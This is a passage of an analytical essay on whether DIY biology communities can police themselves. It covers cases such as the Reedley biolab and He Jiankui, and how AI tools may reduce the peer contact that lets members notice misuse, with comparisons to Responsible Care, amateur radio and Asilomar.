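Zayner first expressed regret later that month. In a longer account that November, he wrote that he had not come across as taking the experiment seriously, and that he was sorry other people had then injected themselves with "gene therapies" that had little scientific basis. Criticism may have contributed to his change of heart, but he wrote that the imitators troubled him. The US Food and Drug Administration had also warned in November 2017 that selling gene therapies for self-administration was illegal, so it is even harder to credit the community with changing his mind.

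Despite his earlier regret, Zayner and two other biohackers injected themselves with a homemade COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 and documented the experiment online.

The evidence from community labs is more encouraging. Drawing on interviews with 38 practitioners, supporters, critics and observers, Guerrini and colleagues concluded in 2019 that self-regulation appeared to be working "reasonably well thus far" in discouraging dangerous uses of CRISPR on people. They also expected risky human experiments to become more common as amateurs grew more skilled. The Wilson Center's 2018 report on a workshop about citizen-led medical research distinguishes the self-experiments in the news from the work done in community labs such as BioCurious.

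Lab rules are a plausible reason for the difference. BioCurious generally bars work with human samples, except saliva and cheek cells under certain conditions, and forbids members from trying to make organisms that cause human disease. At HiveBio, a community lab in Seattle, a safety board had to approve every new project unanimously. But these rules deal more with safety than ethics. BioCurious tells members it will not judge whether their experiments are ethical.

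Several of the biohackers interviewed had become more careful about what they posted on YouTube and social media, at least partly because they feared that someone might copy an experiment, get hurt and sue. If people respond to such pressure by publishing less, fewer imitators will get hurt, but self-policing could become harder because other biologists will have less chance to see a worrying project and object.

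### Who found the hidden laboratories in Reedley and Las Vegas?

Two linked discoveries in the western United States show how hidden biological work comes to light when nobody involved belongs to the DIY biology community. Jia Bei Zhu ran a company in Fresno, California, that sold COVID-19 tests. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, a customer sued and obtained a court-ordered inspection of the premises in mid-2022. The inspection revealed a dirty warehouse with laboratory animals and several refrigerators of pathogens and toxins, some in juice and soda containers. Zhu then renamed the business and moved it to Reedley, a nearby town of 26,000 people.

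His employees could have noticed problems much earlier. Prosecutors said Zhu had deliberately hired inexperienced people who would not ask questions, including former supermarket workers and mobile-phone salespeople. Several testified that they knew they were deceiving customers but went along because they feared losing their jobs and what Zhu might do to them. They may not have understood what was in the refrigerators, but their silence about the fraud shows that people who see wrongdoing at work may not report it.

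*Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a November 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes how Jesalyn Harper, a code-enforcement officer, found the lab in December 2022. She noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to have been empty for more than a decade. She knocked, and three women in lab coats let her in. Inside she found thousands of vials, some labeled with the names of diseases, and about 1,000 mice in crowded cages.

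Harper told the county and the FBI. Local officials say the FBI told her about two months later that it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction in the building. She and her colleagues kept investigating, obtained a warrant and searched the warehouse in March 2023.

Accounts of the danger differ. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis, and a freezer labeled "Ebola", according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The congressional committee complained that too little testing had been done to know the risk, and it saw no clear reason why a seller of fake tests would need pathogens and mice. Federal prosecutors have since said that the CDC, the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration determined that the animals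 and pathogens were part of a failed attempt to manufacture tests and had posed no risk to people. This is the best-supported explanation, although many vials were unlabeled or marked in a code that officials never fully deciphered.

In May 2026 a jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts of fraud, selling substandard medical devices and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. He had sold more than a million tests for nearly $4 million. Mid Valley Times' *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (2026) notes that none of the charges related to the stored pathogens. His lawyers have asked for a new trial. As of late October, the court had scheduled a hearing on that request for 16 November and sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

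The second discovery came while Zhu was in jail awaiting trial. A woman who gave her name only as Kelly had cleaned a house he owned in Las Vegas. KTNV's *Police source describes falling deathly ill after entering garage* cites court records in which she told the FBI that the garage was normally locked, but that she once found it open and noticed a foul "hospital" smell. About five days after going in, in April 2025, she and another employee became so ill that they had trouble breathing and could not get out of bed. Good Morning America (2026) also reported her saying that others who had spent time in the house fell ill.

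Kelly contacted the FBI on 9 January 2026, about nine months after her illness, and officers searched the house on 31 January. SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a slide presentation by the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center, traces the material to California. The material went first to an unlicensed lab site in Las Vegas and then, in late 2023, to the house, a short-term rental. It was therefore there for about two years while guests stayed in the house.

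Investigators removed 1,266 samples and had tested 15 by the time of the presentation. The slide lists influenza A and B beside the number tested. Nobody has publicly established that anything in the garage made the cleaners ill, and their symptoms have many common causes. Zhu's lawyer said his client had no part in any biolab at the house, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Prosecutors later dropped federal gun charges against the property manager, who still faced a state charge over hazardous waste, according to KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped* (2026).

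Neither site belonged to a DIY biology group, and nobody has shown that either was part of a weapons effort, so they do not count against the community's record. But they contradict the idea that anyone doing biology outside an institution will eventually have to deal with other biologists. Zhu's business bought equipment, employed people and kept a thousand mice, and the published accounts show no contact with a community lab.

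The people who noticed had ordinary reasons to be there and no training in biology. They noticed signs that a more careful operator could have avoided, such as useless products, an illegal hose and a bad smell. A person working quietly with a few tubes in a spare room would be much harder for a passer-by to notice. Noticing was also not enough by itself. About six months passed between the inspection in Fresno and Harper's visit to Reedley, and when she called the FBI, it looked for a weapon, did not find one and closed the case. The bureau was right about the weapon if the prosecutors' explanation is correct, but its decision left a town official to deal with a building full of unidentified vials.

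### Suppliers, friends and family

An older case comes closer to what people fear from a lone biologist. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, misrepresented himself to a supplier and ordered plague bacteria by post. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he called to ask why the delivery was taking so long, and they alerted the authorities. Police recovered the vials unopened. Having the bacteria was not a crime at the time, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. He pleaded guilty and received probation, and in 1996 Congress ordered tighter rules on transfers of dangerous pathogens.

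No DIY biology movement existed in 1995 to notice Harris, but he still had to deal with a supplier. Checks on orders have an advantage because people can avoid other hobbyists more easily than they can avoid buying supplies. Still, the alarm depended on some luck, since his impatient phone call made the staff suspicious and a calmer customer might have attracted no attention.

In 1998, an acquaintance told the FBI that Harris had anthrax, which is the kind of report that advocates of self-policing hope for. Agents arrested him near Las Vegas, but the material turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain.

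Research on terrorism suggests that an attacker's acquaintances often know something in advance. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone or with one other person. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told family or friends about their intention. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, found that most of the 55 lone attackers they studied were poor at keeping secrets and tended to give away their motives or abilities months or even years before the attack.

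These findings support the idea behind self-policing, that people who plan violence are seldom as isolated as they seem. They are less reassuring about how often the people around them act on what they know. If 64 per cent of attackers told someone and half of those confidants informed the police (the half is an invented figure), the police would hear about roughly a third of attackers. Both studies also relied heavily on press reports of known cases, most of which involved guns or bombs. Someone who spends months on a biological project has longer to let something slip, but may also be more careful.

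The confidants in these studies were mostly family and friends, not laboratory colleagues. They may hear a threat without being able to tell whether the person's equipment at home makes it credible, while a fellow biologist who could judge the equipment may never hear the threat. Members of a community lab can both hear a threat and judge it only if they know one another well enough to talk about more than their experiments.

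## Does AI remove the human contact that self-policing needs?

AI probably removes some of the human contact that self-policing needs. The best evidence comes from programming, where people now ask AI many questions they once asked each other. Newcomers seem to have changed their habits most. No comparable study of amateur biologists appears to exist. Biologists still need laboratories for their experiments, so AI is unlikely to end all contact between them, but self-policing can lose much of its value well before all contact ends.

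### What a question gives away

A commenter on the 2023 post *Public Weights?* compared ways to learn dangerous biology without an AI model. Questioning an expert may arouse suspicion, and taking a class leaves a trail. Textbooks are the most private, but the reader has to do far more of the thinking. A model on one's own computer is as private as a textbook and gives much of the help a teacher would.

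The commenter thought this restraint was mostly psychological, because people who set out to trick experts often find it surprisingly easy, but most people are not skilled criminals and avoid anything that feels suspicious. If so, having to ask someone protects the public even when the person asked notices nothing, because some people never dare to ask. Records of reports would not show this effect or its disappearance.

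The objection assumes that beginners used to need other people, and the Active Site trial casts some doubt on that. A few participants with only the internet completed all the core tasks without asking anyone for help, though they worked in a laboratory that somebody else had stocked.

Neither group had a teacher, so the trial can't show whether AI replaces one. Testing that would require a third group of beginners who could question an experienced biologist. The trial does give an idea of how many questions a beginner has. Hong and colleagues report that the AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions that participants typically attended. A beginner wouldn't ask a colleague that many questions, but a colleague who heard even a few dozen of them would have a fair idea of the project.

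### Do people ask AI instead of one another?

Programmers have long answered each other's questions in public on the website Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 per cent relative to those sites, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*. Del Rio-Chanona attributed this to people asking ChatGPT questions in private instead of posting them "where everybody can see them and learn from them".

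AI doesn't account for all of Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster, and notes that it sped up in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

The kinds of question people ask have also changed. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that the share of basic questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. These figures don't show how many advanced questions remain. For self-policing, the loss of basic questions about technique removes little information, because they reveal little about a person's purpose. People still ask advanced questions, which are more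 likely to reveal what they are working on. But asking basic questions is also how newcomers get to know people.

In *Coding Alone?*, Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. After AI coding tools arrived, comments that asked questions fell by 43 per cent and first contacts with strangers fell by 18.5 per cent. Of the 237 developers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said they had asked other developers for help less often since adopting AI. However, only 8.6 per cent of those invited replied, and some conversations may have moved to private channels that Jiang could not see.

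The same thing happens among people who know each other. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Employees now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one person said junior staff came with questions less often. These employees work at an AI company and get early access to its tools, so they may be ahead of everyone else in making this change.

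Contact can also continue but become less useful for self-policing. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Thirteen described AI coming between them and the classmates they asked for help. Some classmates told them to try ChatGPT, and others pasted the question into ChatGPT and passed back its answer. Someone who pastes in a question may not think about it or wonder why the other person asked it.

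Most people who prefer AI have innocent reasons. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) cites earlier research in which students who were introverted or afraid to ask for help particularly valued getting it without asking in public. Such innocent use also makes detection harder, because a beginner who made good progress without ever asking anyone for help might once have seemed odd but now seems normal.

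In the Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026), 79 per cent of 63 respondents used AI in their research, but that does not show that they ask colleagues for help less often. Any such drop may well be smaller than in programming, where AI can often do the whole job and programmers do not share a lab.

### How lost visibility affects reporting

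How much misuse a community reports depends partly on how much its members see. Suppose, using invented figures, that members see 80 per cent of attempts at misuse, recognise half of what they see and report half of what they recognise. They then report 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, of all attempts. If AI lets people work with less contact, so that members see only 30 per cent of attempts, and the other rates stay the same, they report 7.5 per cent.

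| Invented case | Visible | Recognised, if visible | Reported, if recognised | Share of all attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Visibility falls | 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Members get better training | 30% | 75% | 50% | 11% |
| Members recognise everything they see | 30% | 100% | 50% | 15% |

Training members to recognise more attempts cannot fully make up the loss on its own, because they would have to recognise 133 per cent of the attempts they saw to get back to 20 per cent. Persuading them to report more often would also help, but they can never report more than the 30 per cent they see.

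AI would have to replace a lot of contact to cause such a large fall. Suppose that each conversation about a project has a 4 per cent chance of making it visible, independently of the others. With 40 conversations, the chance that at least one makes the project visible is 80 per cent. To reduce that chance to 31 per cent, AI would have to replace about three quarters of the conversations, leaving nine. If it replaced 43 per cent of them, matching the fall in public questions that Jiang found, 23 would remain. The chance of visibility would then be 61 per cent, and members would report about 15 per cent of attempts.

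That calculation uses an average. A person planning harm has the most to gain from avoiding conversation, so their visibility could fall much further than other people's. But the most careful of them presumably said little before AI existed, and the community would have missed them anyway. Detection probably suffers most for those who are neither very skilled nor very discreet, because they used to need help and were likely to give themselves away when asking for it.

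### Does laboratory work still bring people together?

An AI tutor can't supply a room, an incubator or chemicals. Someone who needs expensive equipment may still have to join a shared lab, where other members can see the work even if that person takes every question to a chatbot. This argument works well for people who depend on a community lab, but less well for the many who have some equipment at home or for a business like Zhu's that buys its own.

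Buying supplies involves other people, but a supplier's staff, like those who caught Larry Wayne Harris, are not members of the buyer's community. The need for materials is therefore a better argument for checks by suppliers than for self-policing. The need for hands-on skill doesn't guarantee contact either, since the Active Site participants relied heavily on YouTube, and learning from a video doesn't involve meeting anyone who might become suspicious.

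Automated laboratories could weaken the reply further. A cloud lab is a highly automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by specifying experiments through software, according to a US government definition quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*. Customers don't need to work at a bench, so no other amateur is nearby. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned that cloud labs could let non-state actors outsource some of the expertise that has held them back. It added that most cloud labs, but not all, screen orders for malicious activity.

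According to the forum post, however, people greatly overstate the number of cloud labs, and raising false alarms could alienate allies whom biosecurity needs. If there are only a few cloud labs, they can have little effect on detection today, and a government can more easily find out what each one checks.

The operator of a cloud lab also has a written instruction for every step, while a neighbour in a community lab sees tubes of clear liquid and has to guess or ask. The operator may not use that advantage, however. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that managing the risk from cloud labs depends on awareness among the people involved.

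For now, automated labs such as AutoDNA in Shanghai also need people in the room, who may notice something strange as they work. As the machines become more reliable, fewer people will handle the work, and chance discoveries like the cleaner's in Las Vegas will become rarer. The operator will then have to look for misuse deliberately. The same change happens to a lesser extent in a community lab that buys a robot, because a member can start a run and go home.

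### Can the AI company take the place of the suspicious teacher?

When a company hosts the model, it can still observe the beginner. The 2023 commenter noted that a visible policy warning reminds users of this, and that they can't know what other monitoring is in place. The company can also keep a record of every question, while a teacher hears only a few and forgets most of them.

The teacher, though, also knows whether the student has a plausible reason to ask, can see what the student is doing at the bench, and can ask awkward questions in return. The company sees text from someone it may know only by an email address. If it closes the account, the person's community lab won't normally hear of it. The company won't hear if the lab grows uneasy about a member either, so each may hold evidence that means little without the other's.

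How well AI companies detect misuse is a question about formal controls. Even perfect detection would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, so detection works best against people who use a popular chatbot without much thought. Forum members or a teacher would probably have been most likely to notice these same people.

### More members, but weaker acquaintance

AI might also increase contact by drawing more people into biology. It seemed to help novices get started in the Active Site trial, and Anthropic's staff estimated that they would not have done 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work without it. An amateur encouraged by a chatbot may soon want better equipment and join a community lab. They may equally set up a bench in the garage, and there are no good figures on which happens more often.

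There is better evidence that sociable communities keep their existing members. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that daily visits to Stack Overflow fell by about 12 per cent after ChatGPT's release, but that posting in Reddit's developer forums did not decline. They attribute the difference to stronger social bonds on Reddit. Members of a community lab meet in person, so their bonds should be stronger still. But the data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI was a much poorer substitute for a knowledgeable friend.

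Growth also makes self-policing harder, because a person can know only so many others well. If the limit were 30, everyone in a lab of 31 could know everyone else, but each member of a lab of 301 could know only a tenth of the others. One attentive friend may be enough to notice a problem, but friendships are uneven. If five experienced members introduce 20 newcomers a year, each experienced member has four people to get to know, but with 100 newcomers that rises to 20.

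Newcomers are also the people AI draws away first. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts posting on Stack Overflow rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer users were leaving. If community labs follow the same pattern, members will lose the most contact with newcomers, the people they know least. A lab could give each newcomer a named mentor, but this takes volunteers' time, and the fastest-growing labs will have the least to spare.

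### Can members judge a design they do not understand?

Seeing a project helps little if the observer can't tell what it is. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that biological function still can't be predicted reliably, so controls that inspect the content of a request or design are a poor fit for biology. They propose checking the user instead. If specialised software can't reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do, a volunteer looking at the design has little chance of doing so.

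Members have usually also been able to judge a person by asking them to explain their experiment. Someone who could not explain it had perhaps copied it or had something to hide. AI makes that a weaker sign, because an honest beginner may be unable to explain a design that came from a model. Members may not know that a model was involved. Seven of the 17 students whom Hou and colleagues interviewed brought up shame or stigma about using AI, and one said that people definitely use it but "just don't talk about it".

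Experience still helps people spot flaws in an AI's proposals. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to see what was wrong with it. That proposal concerned software, but the same is likely true of biology, and a lab full of beginners has few people who could spot such flaws.

Members can often recognise trouble without understanding an experiment's design. Whether a person or an AI planned the experiment, they can check the organisms against an approved list and notice when someone hides samples or is not doing the project they described. Members are more likely to catch carelessness and clumsy deception this way than a dangerous project that looks ordinary.

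Members could also ask an AI model whether a project looks worrying. This might make them much better at recognizing dangerous projects, but some models would refuse to discuss the projects that matter most, and a model could assess only what members showed it. AI will also lead to many more harmless designs that members don't understand. Reporting all of them would cause many false alarms, but if members got used to ignoring them, they would miss the rare harmful one. A lab with access to an outside expert could avoid that choice by requiring members to consult the expert before starting work on any design they can't explain.

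## How has self-policing fared in other fields?

Self-policing has worked best where membership is clear, members can see what other members do, and someone can punish misconduct. Amateur radio in the United States meets all three conditions, largely because the government licenses operators. The chemical industry's voluntary programme had no real penalties, and its members cut their pollution no faster than other firms. In professional biology, scientists kept to a voluntary pause on risky genetic experiments in 1974, but in 2018 several knew of a plan to create gene-edited babies and did not report it publicly.

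### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people manage fisheries, forests and irrigation canals that they use in common. She found many communities that had sustained such resources for generations, contrary to the standard theory that users would ruin them unless a government or a private owner took control. She first looked for specific rules that the successful communities shared, but the rules varied too much. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010), she describes looking instead for broader regularities, which she called design principles.

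Four of Ostrom's eight principles bear most directly on DIY biology. A clear boundary separates legitimate users from everyone else. The people who monitor users are users themselves or answer to them. Penalties start very low and increase for repeat offenders. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules. Ostrom cites a review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which supported the principles, finding that lasting systems had most of them and failed systems did not.

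Ostrom also tested self-governance in the laboratory. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared fund whose returns fell if the group put in too much. The group would have earned the most by putting in 36 tokens in total, while theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64. Players who could not communicate put in even more. When they could talk face to face, they usually agreed on a limit and kept to it. When they could pay to fine one another but not talk, they spent so much on fines that they cancelled out the benefit. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum.

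These results apply only partly to dangerous biology. The players learned the group's total after each round, so they knew when somebody had cheated, even if they did not know who. Farmers at the far end of a canal can likewise see that water is missing. A secret biological project leaves no such shortfall to notice. Mild first penalties suit a fisherman who takes too much and will be back next week, but they do little against someone who has to succeed only once.

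### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies tried self-policing after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the main US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that all its members had to adopt.

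The codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the US government's records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each plant, they then calculated the typical emissions for its size and part of the industry, and subtracted them from its actual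 emissions. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than its peers.

Dirtier firms were more likely to belong, and members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to the rest of their sector. The difference in improvement lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method in which firms whose membership never changed provide little information. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme made matters worse, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association looking only at its members' progress could easily have credited its own code with the improvement.

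The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction.

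A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Norms are easier to keep when breaking them hurts the person responsible. If the same is true of community labs, they should be better at biosafety than at biosecurity, since members share the danger from a spill but a person planning misuse intends harm.

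King and Lenox also suggest that the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation more than the environment. Overfishing hurts other fishermen directly, but one chemical firm's pollution hurts the others mainly if the public hears about it. An association can therefore help its members by changing public opinion instead of how the members behave. DIY biologists also share a reputation, and a single scandal could bring restrictions on all of them. That gives them good reason to prevent misuse, but also to deal quietly with a worrying member.

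King and Lenox proposed penalties administered by "informed outsiders". Their model was the American nuclear industry, whose self-policing body inspects power stations. That body had twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that successful programmes tend to have pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules.

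Outside audits alone seem to achieve little. Responsible Care made certification by an outside auditor compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either. Auditors can confirm that a company has the required procedures even when those procedures make little difference, particularly where a code sets no targets.

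The programme continues, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives this figure only for members, though, and King and Lenox's study illustrates why members' progress is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

### Amateur radio

DIYbio.org expected DIY biology to imitate the codes and norms of other hobbies, and its *Safety* page lists ham radio first. Radio amateurs do police themselves, but in the United States the law also regulates them. An amateur must pass an exam to get a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the government regulator, and must identify transmissions with an assigned call sign.

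ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program* describes how the national association of radio amateurs trains volunteers to listen for misconduct and collect evidence. The FCC, the U.S. communications regulator, proposed the scheme after closing several regional offices and cutting its field staff, and it gives priority to the cases that volunteers prepare. An Act of Congress allows the FCC to use amateurs in this way. Applicants must have held a licence for at least three years, have no record of FCC enforcement action and pass an interview (ARRL, 2019).

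The penalties rise in steps, much as Ostrom recommended. ARRL's *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* mentions an operator in Michigan who received an advisory notice about a power limit, and another in Texas who got a final notice that his case was going to the FCC, which might revoke his licence. The monitors also send commendations for good conduct. Few cases are referred for enforcement. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* records 6,221 hours of listening in October and only one referral.

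Most amateur radio operators who get a polite letter probably comply because they care about the hobby's norms, but they also know the FCC could penalize them. In January 2025 the FCC upheld a record $34,000 fine against a licensed amateur who had transmitted on a government channel during firefighting operations and said he was trying to help (ARRL, *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee*).

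Self-policing faces a harder test with people who never accepted the norms, such as Jack Gerritsen of Bell, California. He briefly held an amateur licence in 2001, until the FCC realised that he had a conviction for interfering with police radio (Amateur Radio Newsline, *Unlicensed Radio Operator Gets Newest Warning from FCC*). After a four-year FCC investigation, the U.S. Department of Justice (2006) announced a seven-year prison sentence for Gerritsen, then aged 70, who had disrupted military, Coast Guard and Red Cross communications. According to the FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026), agents heard the operator announce "Jack is back" when they traced a signal to Gerritsen's home in March 2026, after several licensed amateurs had complained of interference.

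Other amateurs noticed Gerritsen and reported him, which is what self-policing is supposed to achieve. But they could not make him stop, and the government took years to do it. That delay was tolerable for radio interference, even though the interference was sometimes serious, but it would not be tolerable for work with a dangerous pathogen.

DIY biology could copy parts of this system by registering members, training monitors and agreeing with an authority on how to refer cases. But violations would be harder to detect. An illegal broadcast reaches everyone within range, and anyone with the right equipment can find the transmitter. An experiment in a spare room gives off no signal, so a licence for biologists would identify only the people who applied for one.

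### Asilomar

Professional biology has a well-known example of self-policing. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, to allow time to assess the hazards. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

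No breach of the 1974 pause is publicly known, but the conditions were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders tended to know one another, and the pause lasted months rather than years. Researchers also had reason to fear that politicians would act if they did not.

The norms became binding in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that built on the Asilomar recommendations. The NIH paid for much of the country's biomedical research, and researchers had to follow the guidelines to keep their grants. Institutions set up biosafety committees to review proposed experiments. The guidelines now cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH money for such work, including projects that somebody else pays for.

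In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and stepped down as head of his division. Neither the Asilomar statement nor his colleagues' disapproval could have cost him the grants.

Funding rules affect only people who want the funding. Private companies could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines, but in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance to bind everyone within its limits. The guidelines are also voluntary for community labs that take no NIH money. Genspace's advisory board checks that the lab follows them anyway, but the NIH can't penalize a self-funded amateur by withdrawing a grant.

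Asilomar is also a precedent for biosafety more than for biosecurity. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda and focused on accidents that well-meaning researchers might cause. Those researchers had a strong reason to cooperate because they were at the greatest risk of infection.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said that such a step would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it, neither of which had happened when Dr He edited the embryos.

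Dr He had not kept his experiment entirely secret. Stephen Quake, whose Stanford laboratory he had once worked in, heard about his intentions and urged him to obtain ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel prize-winning biologist who advised Dr He's company, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved and did not want to be kept informed. Matthew Porteus, a gene-therapy researcher at Stanford, told Dr He in person that the plan was a bad idea. None of the three took part in the experiment, and a Stanford review later cleared Quake of wrongdoing. But nobody who knew spoke out publicly before the twins were born.

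Their accounts suggest that they stayed silent for ordinary reasons. Scientists usually deal with a colleague's bad idea by criticizing it privately, and may then feel they have done their duty. They also expect others to keep their unpublished plans confidential. Quake believed Dr He's assurance that a hospital ethics board had approved the work, but Chinese investigators later concluded that the approval was forged. Above all, it was unclear whom an American should tell about an experiment in China. No international body was responsible for receiving such a report, and China's rules were vague. In 2021 expert advisers to the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report unethical gene editing.

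The case is uncomfortable for supporters of self-policing because the early steps worked and the project still went ahead. Piers Millett had been reassured by the thought that an amateur planning something dangerous would mention it to others first. Dr He sought out other experts, including some of the best-qualified people in the world, and told them his plan. Several told him it was wrong.

Colleagues would presumably be quicker to report a planned attack than an unethical medical experiment. Dr He said he wanted to help families affected by HIV, and his confidants had no reason to think he meant anyone harm. But a DIY biologist, too, is more likely to encounter an ambiguous project with a respectable explanation than an open threat. American community labs at least have an FBI coordinator to call, which Dr He's confidants lacked.

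It was the state that punished Dr He, and only after the births. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

### A pledge by protein designers

Some developers of AI for biology now form their own self-policing community. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. Discussions during and after the summit led to a pledge, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The pledge, Responsible AI x Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), had 186 signatories by April 2025, including the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold.

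The most concrete of the pledge's ten commitments is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazards. Signatories also agreed to evaluate their software for risks, reduce any meaningful ones, hold regular secure meetings about them, and report worrying research. Suggested measures include resolving a serious risk before releasing a tool, or restricting the release if the risk can't be resolved. However, the signatories favour openness by default and state that nobody should exaggerate risks as an excuse to limit it.

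Each signatory may carry out the commitments in whatever way is "appropriate for them". *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found that they offered plenty of principles but relatively little action. This criticism is a little harsh on the promise about DNA suppliers, which an outsider could in theory check against purchase records. It is fairer to the promise to report. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* calls reporting an obligation, but the pledge doesn't say who the "appropriate authorities" are, so it would have been little help to the people who knew about Dr He.

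No public audit of compliance with the pledge appears to exist, so the evidence is indirect. Members of the teams behind ESM3 and Evo 2 signed the pledge, and both teams took the kind of precaution it calls for by leaving certain viral data out of their models' training. But the Evo team had already excluded such data from an earlier model, released shortly before the pledge appeared, so the pledge may have reflected existing good practice more than it changed what developers did. Epoch AI found that hardly any notable biological models had safeguards, but this does not prove that signatories broke the pledge, because many of those models came from non-signatories and some may have posed no risk worth reducing.

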